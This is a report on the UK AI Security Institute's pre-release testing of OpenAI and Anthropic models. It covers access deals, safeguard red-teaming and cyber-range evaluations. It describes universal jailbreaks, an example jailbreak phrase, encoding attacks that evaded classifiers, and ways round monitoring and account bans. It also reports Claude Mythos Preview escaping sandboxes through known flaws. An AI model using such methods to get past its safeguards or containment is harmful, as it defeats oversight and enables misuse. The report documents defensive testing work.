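# The UK AI Security Institute's access to OpenAI and Anthropic models before release

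## The institute and how it came to test unreleased models, 2023 to mid-2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests the most advanced AI models, both for the harm people could do with them and for the harm they might do on their own. It cannot approve, delay or forbid a release. Yet OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, have let its staff test models before release, and in 2025 they also showed it how they guard those models against misuse. No law requires either company to do this, and both are American, so a British minister would have little leverage to demand it.

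News reports often treat access, testing and clearance as the same thing. Access is what a company gives evaluators, such as a connection to an unreleased model or the wording of the rules its filters apply. Testing is the work evaluators then do, within the limits of that access. Clearance is a government's agreement, formal or informal, that a company may release a model. AISI receives access and tests models, but it does not clear them. When ministers set up the institute, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The US government cleared new models in the summer of 2026.

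### A research body inside a ministry

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. Sunak made it a permanent institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of the AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, recalled in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Eleven months later, the institute had more than 30. As of October 2026, AISI reported on its website that it had over 100 technical staff and was a directorate of the department.

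The institute is well funded compared with similar bodies. In 2023 ministers promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. By May 2026 government backing came to £360 million, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, which is high for a civil servant but far less than the multimillion-dollar packages many of them gave up at AI companies. By comparison, the US Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a budget of about $10 million for 2026. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has tested models jointly with AISI.

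AISI's funding came with no legal authority. The UK government said in the founding paper that the institute was not a regulator, that its evaluations were not a pass/fail test, and that its work would depend on companies granting access. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, said in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that the institute wants to preserve its relationships with the companies, which is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". The Labour government that took office in the summer of 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. That November, in *Our First Year*, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, welcomed a government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they thought would give it power and independence. The companies gave AISI all its access in 2024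 and 2025 without any such law.

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government replaced "Safety" with "Security". The government also announced a criminal misuse team, to work with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, interpreted this as a move to align with the new Trump administration. Hogarth replied that the institute had focused on security from the start, but this is hard to reconcile with its founding paper, which listed societal impacts such as bias among four priorities for evaluation. Meyer also thought the institute no longer appeared to be working on the danger of AI escaping human control, but in October 2026 its listed research areas still included alignment and control, the study of how to keep AI systems to their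 makers' intentions and under supervision.

### The promises of 2023

In May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. According to TIME, he surprised them by turning the conversation to risks, and got each to agree that the taskforce could test their latest models before release. Sunak (2023) announced the agreement on 12 June in *PM London Tech Week speech*, saying the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models" for research and safety purposes.

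Because of the "or" in that phrase, a company could keep its word with priority access alone, for example by moving officials to the front of the queue for a model already on sale. The purposes were also loosely defined. The access would help build better tests and improve understanding of opportunities and risks. Sunak did not announce what would happen if a test found something alarming.

Officials then had to work out what access meant in practice. They first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. With the weights, a tester can run a model on government computers and look inside it, rather than only put questions to it. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and a handover to one government would invite the same request from others. According to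 TIME, officials soon realized that the tests they had in mind could run through a chat interface. They dropped the request and conceded in private that it had been a mistake. Irving did not rule out asking again if AISI built a team able to use the weights.

The tests ran on the companies' own computers, where employees might watch. Some researchers feared that a company which knew the questions could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed to type in nothing classified. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they would ask about a harmless one, reasoning that good advice on experimental design applies to both. This workaround is sensible, but it means the testers infer the danger rather than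 measure it directly. A similar arrangement was still in place in July 2026, when Anthropic said on its Transparency Hub that outside evaluators connect through its programming interface, with settings that prevent storage of what they type if the evaluation is eligible for them.

The Bletchley summit brought in more companies but did not make the promise of access much firmer. Governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models before and after deployment. But in the chair's summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments took responsibility for ensuring that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI and Anthropic means the United States. Britain's claim to test their models rested on a weaker statement, that governments remain responsible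 for protecting their citizens wherever companies deploy the models. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Altman and Amodei both welcomed the institute and looked forward to working with it, but neither mentioned handing over a model. The earlier pledges were to the taskforce, so ministers could write only that they would "seek" the same access for its successor.

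### How a test works

In pre-release testing, outsiders evaluate a model before the public or customers can use it. For example, AISI examined OpenAI's o1 before the company released it on 5 December 2024, as the American standards agency NIST recorded in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

How much a pre-release test can find depends heavily on the time available. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three levels of effort that the institute was then piloting. Automated questions and tasks take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a written report. If the results suggest a worrying rise in ability, testers spend another week or two on manual work, in which they devise new attacks, examine individual successes and failures, and bring in some outside expertise. A large jump in ability calls for several weeks of work by specialists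 and perhaps a trial with human volunteers, to see whether the model helps people with a harmful task more than an ordinary search engine does. A company that gives access only a week before launch therefore rules out the most thorough tests.

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. According to The Star, a reporter watched four AISI experts red-team a chatbot in the spring of 2026. They asked it for the ingredients of anthrax, and it declined. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a recipe.

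The chatbot's first, polite refusal was a safeguard. Safeguards are all the measures a company uses to prevent misuse of a model, including training it to refuse, monitoring, account bans and classifiers. A classifier is a separate program that scans requests or answers and flags or blocks harmful ones. Anthropic runs Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on artificial examples generated from written rules.

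A jailbreak is any trick that gets a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many different prohibited requests. For example, telling a model to start each reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help" would be a universal jailbreak if that alone got it to answer questions about poisons, explosives and computer viruses. A universal jailbreak is far more dangerous than one that works on a single question, because an attacker who finds it can reuse it for many other requests.

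Safeguards also make it harder to measure what a model can do. If a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, a tester learns little about how much it knows and has to spend part of the available time getting past the refusals. Testers can avoid this problem by using a helpful-only model, which is a version with the refusals removed. OpenAI gave AISI such versions when the institute examined the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

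### The first tests, 2024

Six months after Bletchley, it was unclear whether the promises had produced much. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to access unreleased models. If true, the MPs wrote in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, this would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust. The committee's notice on the report, carried by WiredGov, described the problem slightly more narrowly, as a failure to access "some developers' models". The committee asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested.

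AISI had already partly answered these suggestions in its progress report earlier that month, where it said that it had tested one unnamed frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The suggestions were therefore too sweeping, but one model was not many after half a year of commitments. The model was probably not OpenAI's or Anthropic's, since the timing fits Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME later revealed that AISI had tested Gemini Ultra before launch and had found no significant new risks.

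What UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* made public that May was a different exercise, on five models that people were already using. AISI named them only by colours. Its staff had run four sets of tests:

- On more than 600 questions in chemistry and biology, most of the models did about as well as experts with doctorates or relevant work experience, who could search the web and take up to an hour over each question.
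- On hacking puzzles, the best models solved more than half of the 83 written for high-school students and made little headway with the 12 for university students. Ten unpublished puzzles, which no model could have met in training, gave comparable results.
- On software tasks, two models completed between 20 and 40 per cent of those that would take a human expert under an hour. No model completed a long one.
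- On safeguards, AISI attacked four of the models with simple methods, one method for each. Every model gave way on almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.

The safeguards result was the most serious. Without an attack, the models mostly refused AISI's private harmful questions, although one answered up to 28 per cent of them. With the attack, the models almost entirely stopped refusing. Their answers did not get noticeably worse, since they were as accurate as before on harmless questions about similar subjects. AISI gave the detailed findings to each developer. It identified the models publicly only by colour, so the public could not tell which company had made which, and it declined to call any of them "safe" or "unsafe". The exercise did not settle the MPs' question. Anyone with an account could have run a version of it, so it demonstrated the institute's skill but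 not how early the companies would give it access.

Anthropic let AISI test a near-final version of its first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AISI shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the US institute reached its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The US institute planned to give the companies feedback, working closely with AISI.

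The two institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and described their methods and findings in a technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024). Both called the exercise joint, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed out that they had run "separate but complementary tests". They found the model better than any other they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. They also found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards. Anthropic confirmed the testing in its documentation for the model. The test of o1 followed in December.

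By the end of 2024 both companies were clearly giving AISI access to models before launch, but it is much harder to establish what the tests changed. The institutes published their findings on Claude on 19 November, four weeks after customers had begun using it. Among the findings was that people could routinely get around its safeguards. AISI often keeps private both its results and whether a company acted on them, and told TIME it does so for reasons of security and intellectual property. Ilott and Leung, who counted 16 models evaluated in the first year, warned against treating the tests as "government safety certificates".

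### The memoranda of 2025

In 2025 the British government signed a memorandum of understanding with each company. Neither is mainly about testing.

Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, signed the first memorandum with Amodei on 13 February. Most of the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is about the use of AI in public services, scientific research and support for start-ups, and Anthropic presented it as a way for people in the UK to get government information through Claude. In the one clause about AISI, the department and Anthropic agree to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and to work together to reduce those risks.

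Kyle and Altman signed the second memorandum, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 21 July as a strategic partnership for growth. The section on technical information in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) makes one firm commitment, that the two sides will collaborate to understand capabilities and security risks and to mitigate those risks. It lists more specific activities only under the words "may include": a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, joint safety research, and work on safeguards.

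Both memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and neither commits the company to showing AISI a model before release. They set no notice period for launches and do not specify whether testers will get a helpful-only version or an ordinary one. They also do not require a company to fix what AISI finds, or to wait for AISI to finish. The American agreements of August 2024 explicitly provided for access before release as well as after.

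Both memoranda refer to an existing partnership with AISI and leave room for separate binding agreements, so the companies may well have agreed to firmer terms in documents that the government has not published. The 2024 tests took place before either memorandum existed. But as of July 2025, no public commitment by OpenAI or Anthropic to the institute was more exact than the "early or priority access" Sunak had described two years before.

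The memoranda also gave the government more to lose from a quarrel with either company over a model that AISI received late or not at all. By July, the department that houses AISI was exploring Claude for public services and talking to OpenAI about a role in its AI Growth Zones, the sites it has picked for new computing infrastructure. TIME had already observed in January that ministers had an incentive not to antagonise companies that could expand or withdraw a local industry.

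## What Anthropic and OpenAI opened to the institute in 2025

The 2025 memoranda did not require either company to show AISI anything in particular, but by that summer both were showing it a great deal. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI described the work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, and Anthropic described it in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The next day, AISI wrote in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had given it the in-depth access it needed, "including non-public tooling and safeguard details".

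That phrase is AISI's own, and it describes access the companies had already given by September 2025. Later reports repeat the phrase as if the access were new. Burges Salmon also misdated the two company posts to 6 October, more than three weeks after they appeared. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, the companies also shared training data, but neither company wrote that it had.

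AISI's post is only a few paragraphs long, so nearly everything public about the work comes from the two companies, which had good reason to present it favorably.

### What the testers received

AISI had grey-box access, which means partial knowledge of a system's internals, such as the labels a classifier assigns or the wording of the policy it enforces. This falls between black-box access, where a tester can only send requests and read the answers, as any customer could, and white-box access, where a tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported handing over weights.

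When a tester with black-box access asks a chatbot about a pathogen and gets nothing useful back, the tester may not know whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the answer, or whether the attempt nearly worked. The tester can only guess and try again. Most of what the companies shared in 2025 reduced this guesswork.

The testers had to get past several layers of protection. OpenAI described these in July 2025 in the system card for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. (A system card is the report a company publishes with a model on its abilities, risks and safeguards.) OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests about biology. A fast classifier picked out any conversation about biology and passed it to a slower monitor, a reasoning model that determined whether the user could see the answer. Automated systems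 and human reviewers also looked for accounts to ban.

Both companies gave AISI prototypes of their safeguards. Anthropic supplied several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, and AISI and CAISI each tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Testers can find flaws in a prototype before any customer is exposed to them, while engineers can still change the design.

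Both companies also supplied helpful-only models, which have a second use in testing safeguards. Some jailbreaks get a model to answer, but the answer is garbled or wrong. Testers can compare it with the answer from the model's helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse, to see whether the jailbreak extracted anything useful.

The testers could also choose how much protection to test against. Anthropic provided versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, and OpenAI switched off some protections during tests. A tester can then develop an attack on an easy target and adapt it to harder ones. Testing one layer at a time also exposes weaknesses that another layer hides. For example, if the monitor blocks every harmful answer, it hides a failure in the refusal training until someone gets past the monitor.

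Much of biology is useful for both medicine and weapons, so a tester who has not read a company's policy cannot be sure whether an answer is a failure of the safeguards or something the company permits. OpenAI sorted such content into three categories: weaponisation, high-risk dual use and low-risk dual use, the last of which covers general explanations that would not help anyone do laboratory work. For example, sixteen other testers of ChatGPT Agent, all experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates, made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed some of these and decided on review that the others were allowed content. AISI had OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse, and Anthropic gave government testers its list of specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards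 and the vulnerabilities it already knew about, so the testers did not have to rediscover them.

Two of the items gave the testers feedback as they worked. At OpenAI, AISI could read the monitor's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. At Anthropic, government testers could see classifier scores in real time. Outsiders without this access learn little from a failed attempt except that it failed. With the scores, testers could see whether their latest change had brought an attempt closer to success, and with the monitor's reasoning, they could see why it had flagged an attempt.

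Finally, OpenAI suspended its account bans for AISI. Users who repeatedly probe a model for dangerous biological information can ordinarily expect to be banned. If that had applied to AISI's testers, they might have found only the weaknesses that take few attempts to discover.

### Attack, report, repair and retest

In May 2025, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI described the work as ongoing and not tied to any one launch. The first rounds used an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards, and OpenAI supplied the biological questions that AISI had to get the model to answer.

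In each round, AISI attacked a prototype and reported what it found, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before AISI attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to AISI's results. Over four rounds, AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven before it published the system card, and planned to send the updated system back to AISI for more testing.

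By the end of the summer, AISI had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. According to OpenAI, some led to engineering changes in the product, some to corrections in how the system enforced OpenAI's policies, and some to further training of the classifiers. OpenAI also turned the universal jailbreaks AISI had found against its monitors into a test set to measure whether each new version of the monitoring did better.

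Some of the most useful findings came from testing the whole product, not only the model. AISI identified ways for harmful material to enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Better classifiers would not have solved this, because the material did not reach them. OpenAI fixed these gaps by changing the product's configuration.

The time AISI had was as unusual as the depth of its access. METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own, had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) found no sign that any leading company had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, the minimum under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The comparison is inexact because the paper covers tests of what a model can do, while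 AISI spent the summer on safeguards that OpenAI carried over from one product to the next. Even so, a tester with 20 business days could hardly have completed four rounds of attack and repair.

OpenAI reported that AISI considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger than before. OpenAI added that, towards the end of the testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. This is plausible, but it is OpenAI's account of AISI's view, and AISI did not repeat it in its own post.

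OpenAI also reports in the same post that American testers at CAISI, not AISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers' demonstration worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

### Why Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards

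Anthropic listed five examples of what the government testers had found. Several were ways of disguising a harmful request or answer so that the classifiers did not recognise it. In another, the testers built an automated system that improved attacks step by step, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic credited AISI and CAISI jointly and did not specify which had found what.

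The most consequential finding came from a universal jailbreak the testers developed, which encoded harmful exchanges in a form that Anthropic's standard detection methods missed. Anthropic concluded that the weakness lay in the design of its safeguards and restructured them to deal with the whole class of attacks. Teaching its classifiers to recognise this one attack would have been quicker, but an attacker could probably have got around that with a variation on the same idea.

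This is the clearest case from 2025 of AISI and CAISI leading a company to redesign a system rather than only repair it. Anthropic did not explain what it had changed or how well the new design held up, so outsiders cannot verify the improvement. The testing continued afterwards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the system and thanks AISI, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of it.

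Anthropic concluded that long collaborations uncover more complex weaknesses than single evaluations, because the testers come to know the system well. During critical phases, it was in daily contact with the testers. It also runs public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It finds that these bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle flaws.

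### What a bypass or a failed search proves

AISI's access made it much more likely to find weaknesses but also makes its findings harder to interpret. For example, several groups attacked GPT-5 under different conditions, and OpenAI described their results in a single system card.

FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5 through OpenAI's API. It found partial weaknesses and one possible way past the monitoring, but the answers obtained this way were much worse. It did not find a method that evaded every layer of defense and still produced good answers.

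AISI found several ways to bypass GPT-5's refusal training without making the answers worse, although OpenAI's monitor flagged the outputs. One further attack evaded every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card. Attacks therefore remained after the seven patches from earlier rounds, even though GPT-5 used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT Agent.

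If OpenAI had relied on FAR.AI alone, it could have launched GPT-5 without knowing that a complete bypass existed. A failed search means little unless the testers state how many hours they spent and what access they had. OpenAI didn't say how many hours AISI spent, and AISI had been studying the same safeguards since the spring, so the effect of its inside knowledge can't be separated from the effect of a longer search.

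A criminal might not have found what AISI found, because an outsider would have had no view of the monitor's reasoning, no copy of the policy and no protection from bans. OpenAI argued that anyone developing the complete bypass under ordinary conditions would have set off numerous warnings and eventually lost the account. It had some evidence for this from the tests of ChatGPT Agent, when it sent two days of red-teamers' conversations through its normal enforcement process. The process flagged every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts.

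AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of that system card, disputes how much protection bans give and predicts that determined users will get around them. OpenAI has measures to catch people who return under new accounts, but the two-day trial did not show how well these work against someone trying to stay hidden. The argument that bans limit misuse is convincing for casual misuse but much weaker for a patient, well-funded group, the kind of attacker most likely to pursue a biological weapon.

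A bypass that depends on inside knowledge is still worth finding because it shows which protections would fail if the design leaked or an employee passed it on.

AI Lab Watch also pointed out that once a company has fixed the weaknesses its testers found, nobody knows how hard the next one will be to find. The count of seven patched attacks does not show this. Retesting matters as much as the repair because finding out would take a new search of the repaired system, with the effort recorded.

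OpenAI gave more precise figures for its own contractors' work. It hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to attack GPT-5 over ten days. In about 380 hours, they reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Only three contained information specific enough to be of practical use for a weapon, and OpenAI's monitor would have blocked all three.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a good example of how to report a failed search for jailbreaks. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one area of misuse. By this standard, its testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They reported the cost of searching the latter two as a minimum, without calling either model secure. An attacker using the same method would probably have to spend at least that much, and possibly far more, to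 find a reliable jailbreak.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

In December 2025, AISI published its own measure of the effort needed to get around models' safeguards in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems. The report compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, which got the model to answer prohibited biology questions 98 per cent of the time. The second required over seven hours and a newly invented attack, which succeeded 89 per cent of the time. AISI described this as a roughly 40-fold increase in expert effort.

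This evidence from the testers themselves supports the companies' statements that some safeguards improved a great deal. However, the ratio is more reassuring than the times, since seven hours is a working day for one specialist. AISI had also found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

AISI expected a novice to need far longer than an expert. It also cautioned that a success rate measures only whether the model complies, not whether its answer is accurate or usable by a beginner. The comparison covers two systems, in the area that companies defend most heavily, and omits what inside access the testers had.

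Other comparisons in the same report give a more mixed picture of progress. The times AISI recorded for finding a strong universal jailbreak varied widely:

- For two recent models from different companies, biological misuse took 30 minutes on one and about ten times as long on the other.
- On a single model, the search took five hours for biological requests but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests.
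- An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, took 20 minutes, against five hours for a well-defended closed one.

The 40-fold rise does not show a general rate of improvement, because a company can protect its model well against questions about viruses and poorly against everything else. AISI attributed the differences mostly to how much effort and money companies had put into their defences. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

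In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, the number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak may also become a less useful measure of how safe a system is.

### What a company risks by sharing

The information that helps AISI find weaknesses would help a thief or a rival just as much. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined this problem, drawing on 39 experts, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They adopted three levels of access from Charnock and colleagues, corresponding to black-box, grey-box and white-box, and rated how much each type of access would contribute to each kind of harm.

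A high rating means the harm would be much harder to cause without that access. Medium means the access helps but is not the main route, and low means its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash marks an unrated combination.

| Type of access | Model theft | Rebuilding its capabilities | Tampering with the model | Jailbreaks | Use as a weapon | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access outlasting the test |
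|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
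| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Even ordinary questions and answers carry some risk, since a rival can collect enough of a model's answers to train an imitation. Access that allows changes to a model's internals is the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove its safety training or plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. Read access to the weights makes it possible to steal them, which the companies feared when they refused British officials' request for them in 2023.

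The access AISI had in 2025 does not fit neatly into one row. Hurel and colleagues' grey-box level includes the right to fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) and to see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Neither company listed these among the things it gave AISI. AISI's testers could examine the safeguards in detail but, as far as the posts show, not the inner workings of the underlying model.

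This was a sensible trade for the companies because they didn't have to share their most valuable property, but they still risked leaks and theft. The list of known vulnerabilities that Anthropic shared is close to what the matrix calls evaluation results, which have a high risk of accidental exposure. A leaked list would show an attacker where to begin. Helpful-only models are a greater worry because anyone who steals one has no safeguards to defeat. OpenAI included its controls against the theft of such a model in its case that ChatGPT Agent was safe to release.

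A leak of this kind happened in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

The ratings are only indicative. Some of the threats are theoretical, and Hurel and colleagues expect to revise the matrix as evidence accumulates. Google, which has an interest in how much outsiders see, supported the project. The matrix covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators. AISI is part of a government, though not a regulator, so the ratings apply to it only by analogy.

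To reduce these risks, Hurel and colleagues recommend giving testers only the access their task requires, with credentials that expire automatically. They also recommend logging and reviewing sessions to catch anyone using a test as cover for copying the model. Such logging is hard to reconcile with the companies' early promise to keep no logs of AISI's tests. The promise protects the tests, but it makes it harder for the companies to notice a stolen login. In 2025, a stolen login could have given a thief access to a model without refusals, on an account that OpenAI had agreed not to ban.

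## Spring 2026: the tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anyone who doubted the company's account of the model could not try it themselves, as they could with models launched in 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction.

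Few outsiders could check these claims, and a company can profit from a reputation for having built something too dangerous to sell. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, suggesting that "fear-based marketing" is an effective way to justify keeping control of AI. METR and the research group Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before the announcement. The Star reported that AISI was the only non-American government body to receive the model for safety testing. According to Transformer, central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that they were at a disadvantage. Even CISA, the American agency that helps defend civilian networks, reportedly lacked the model.

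AISI published its first results six days after the announcement. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, after AISI had tested it too. OpenAI gave AISI one version representative of the planned release and another that refused fewer requests about hacking. CAISI received a similar pair.

### Short tasks and a simulated company

AISI measured hacking ability partly with 95 short capture-the-flag tasks at four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In each task, the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden text, the flag. The tasks cover skills such as breaking into websites, cracking codes and working out what a program does without seeing its source. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's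 *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Each of these tasks tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack on a company requires dozens of steps in the right order. To test this, AISI built "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated computer network where attacks can be tried safely. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that ends with the theft of sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and exploit common flaws, such as unpatched software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

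Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI reported on GPT-5.5 on 30 April. On the expert-level short tasks, the model scored 71.4 per cent, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview's 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4 per cent. Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at The Last Ones.

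The published scores for both models changed within weeks. The table's 23 April row comes from OpenAI's system card, and the other rows are AISI's results.

| Date of report | Model | Expert-level tasks | Completed The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Mythos Preview | 73% | 3 of 10 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 1 of 10 |
| 30 April | Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
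| 13 May | Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| 13 May | GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |

The April figures are too imprecise to rank the two models. OpenAI gave a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.5's earlier expert-level score, so a lead of less than three points means little, and one extra success in ten attempts also means little. It matters more that two companies had models that could complete the attack, when a month earlier no company was known to have one. According to Axios, Anthropic had estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, but OpenAI did so in a little over two weeks.

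According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's explanation for this was that models increasingly gained hacking ability as a by-product of getting better at programming and working independently, without companies having to train for it. If so, one company can give defenders only a little more time by holding back a model, because its competitors will reach the same ability in the ordinary course of their work.

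### What the simulated network left out

The Last Ones was an easier target than most real companies. The model began with access to the network, so it didn't have to break in from outside. Nobody was defending the network, and it lacked the usual defensive software. The model was also not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

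Neither model completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview's failure was weak evidence that industrial equipment was safe from it, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers before reaching the simulated industrial equipment.

Anthropic's system card includes results from outside testers it does not name, but their findings on the simulated networks closely match AISI's. These testers also checked whether Mythos Preview could break out of a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain a program. It was very good at escaping through known flaws and configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, since it suggests that routine maintenance still offered considerable protection in April.

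The tests also understated the models' abilities. AISI capped each attempt on a range at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens could expect better results.

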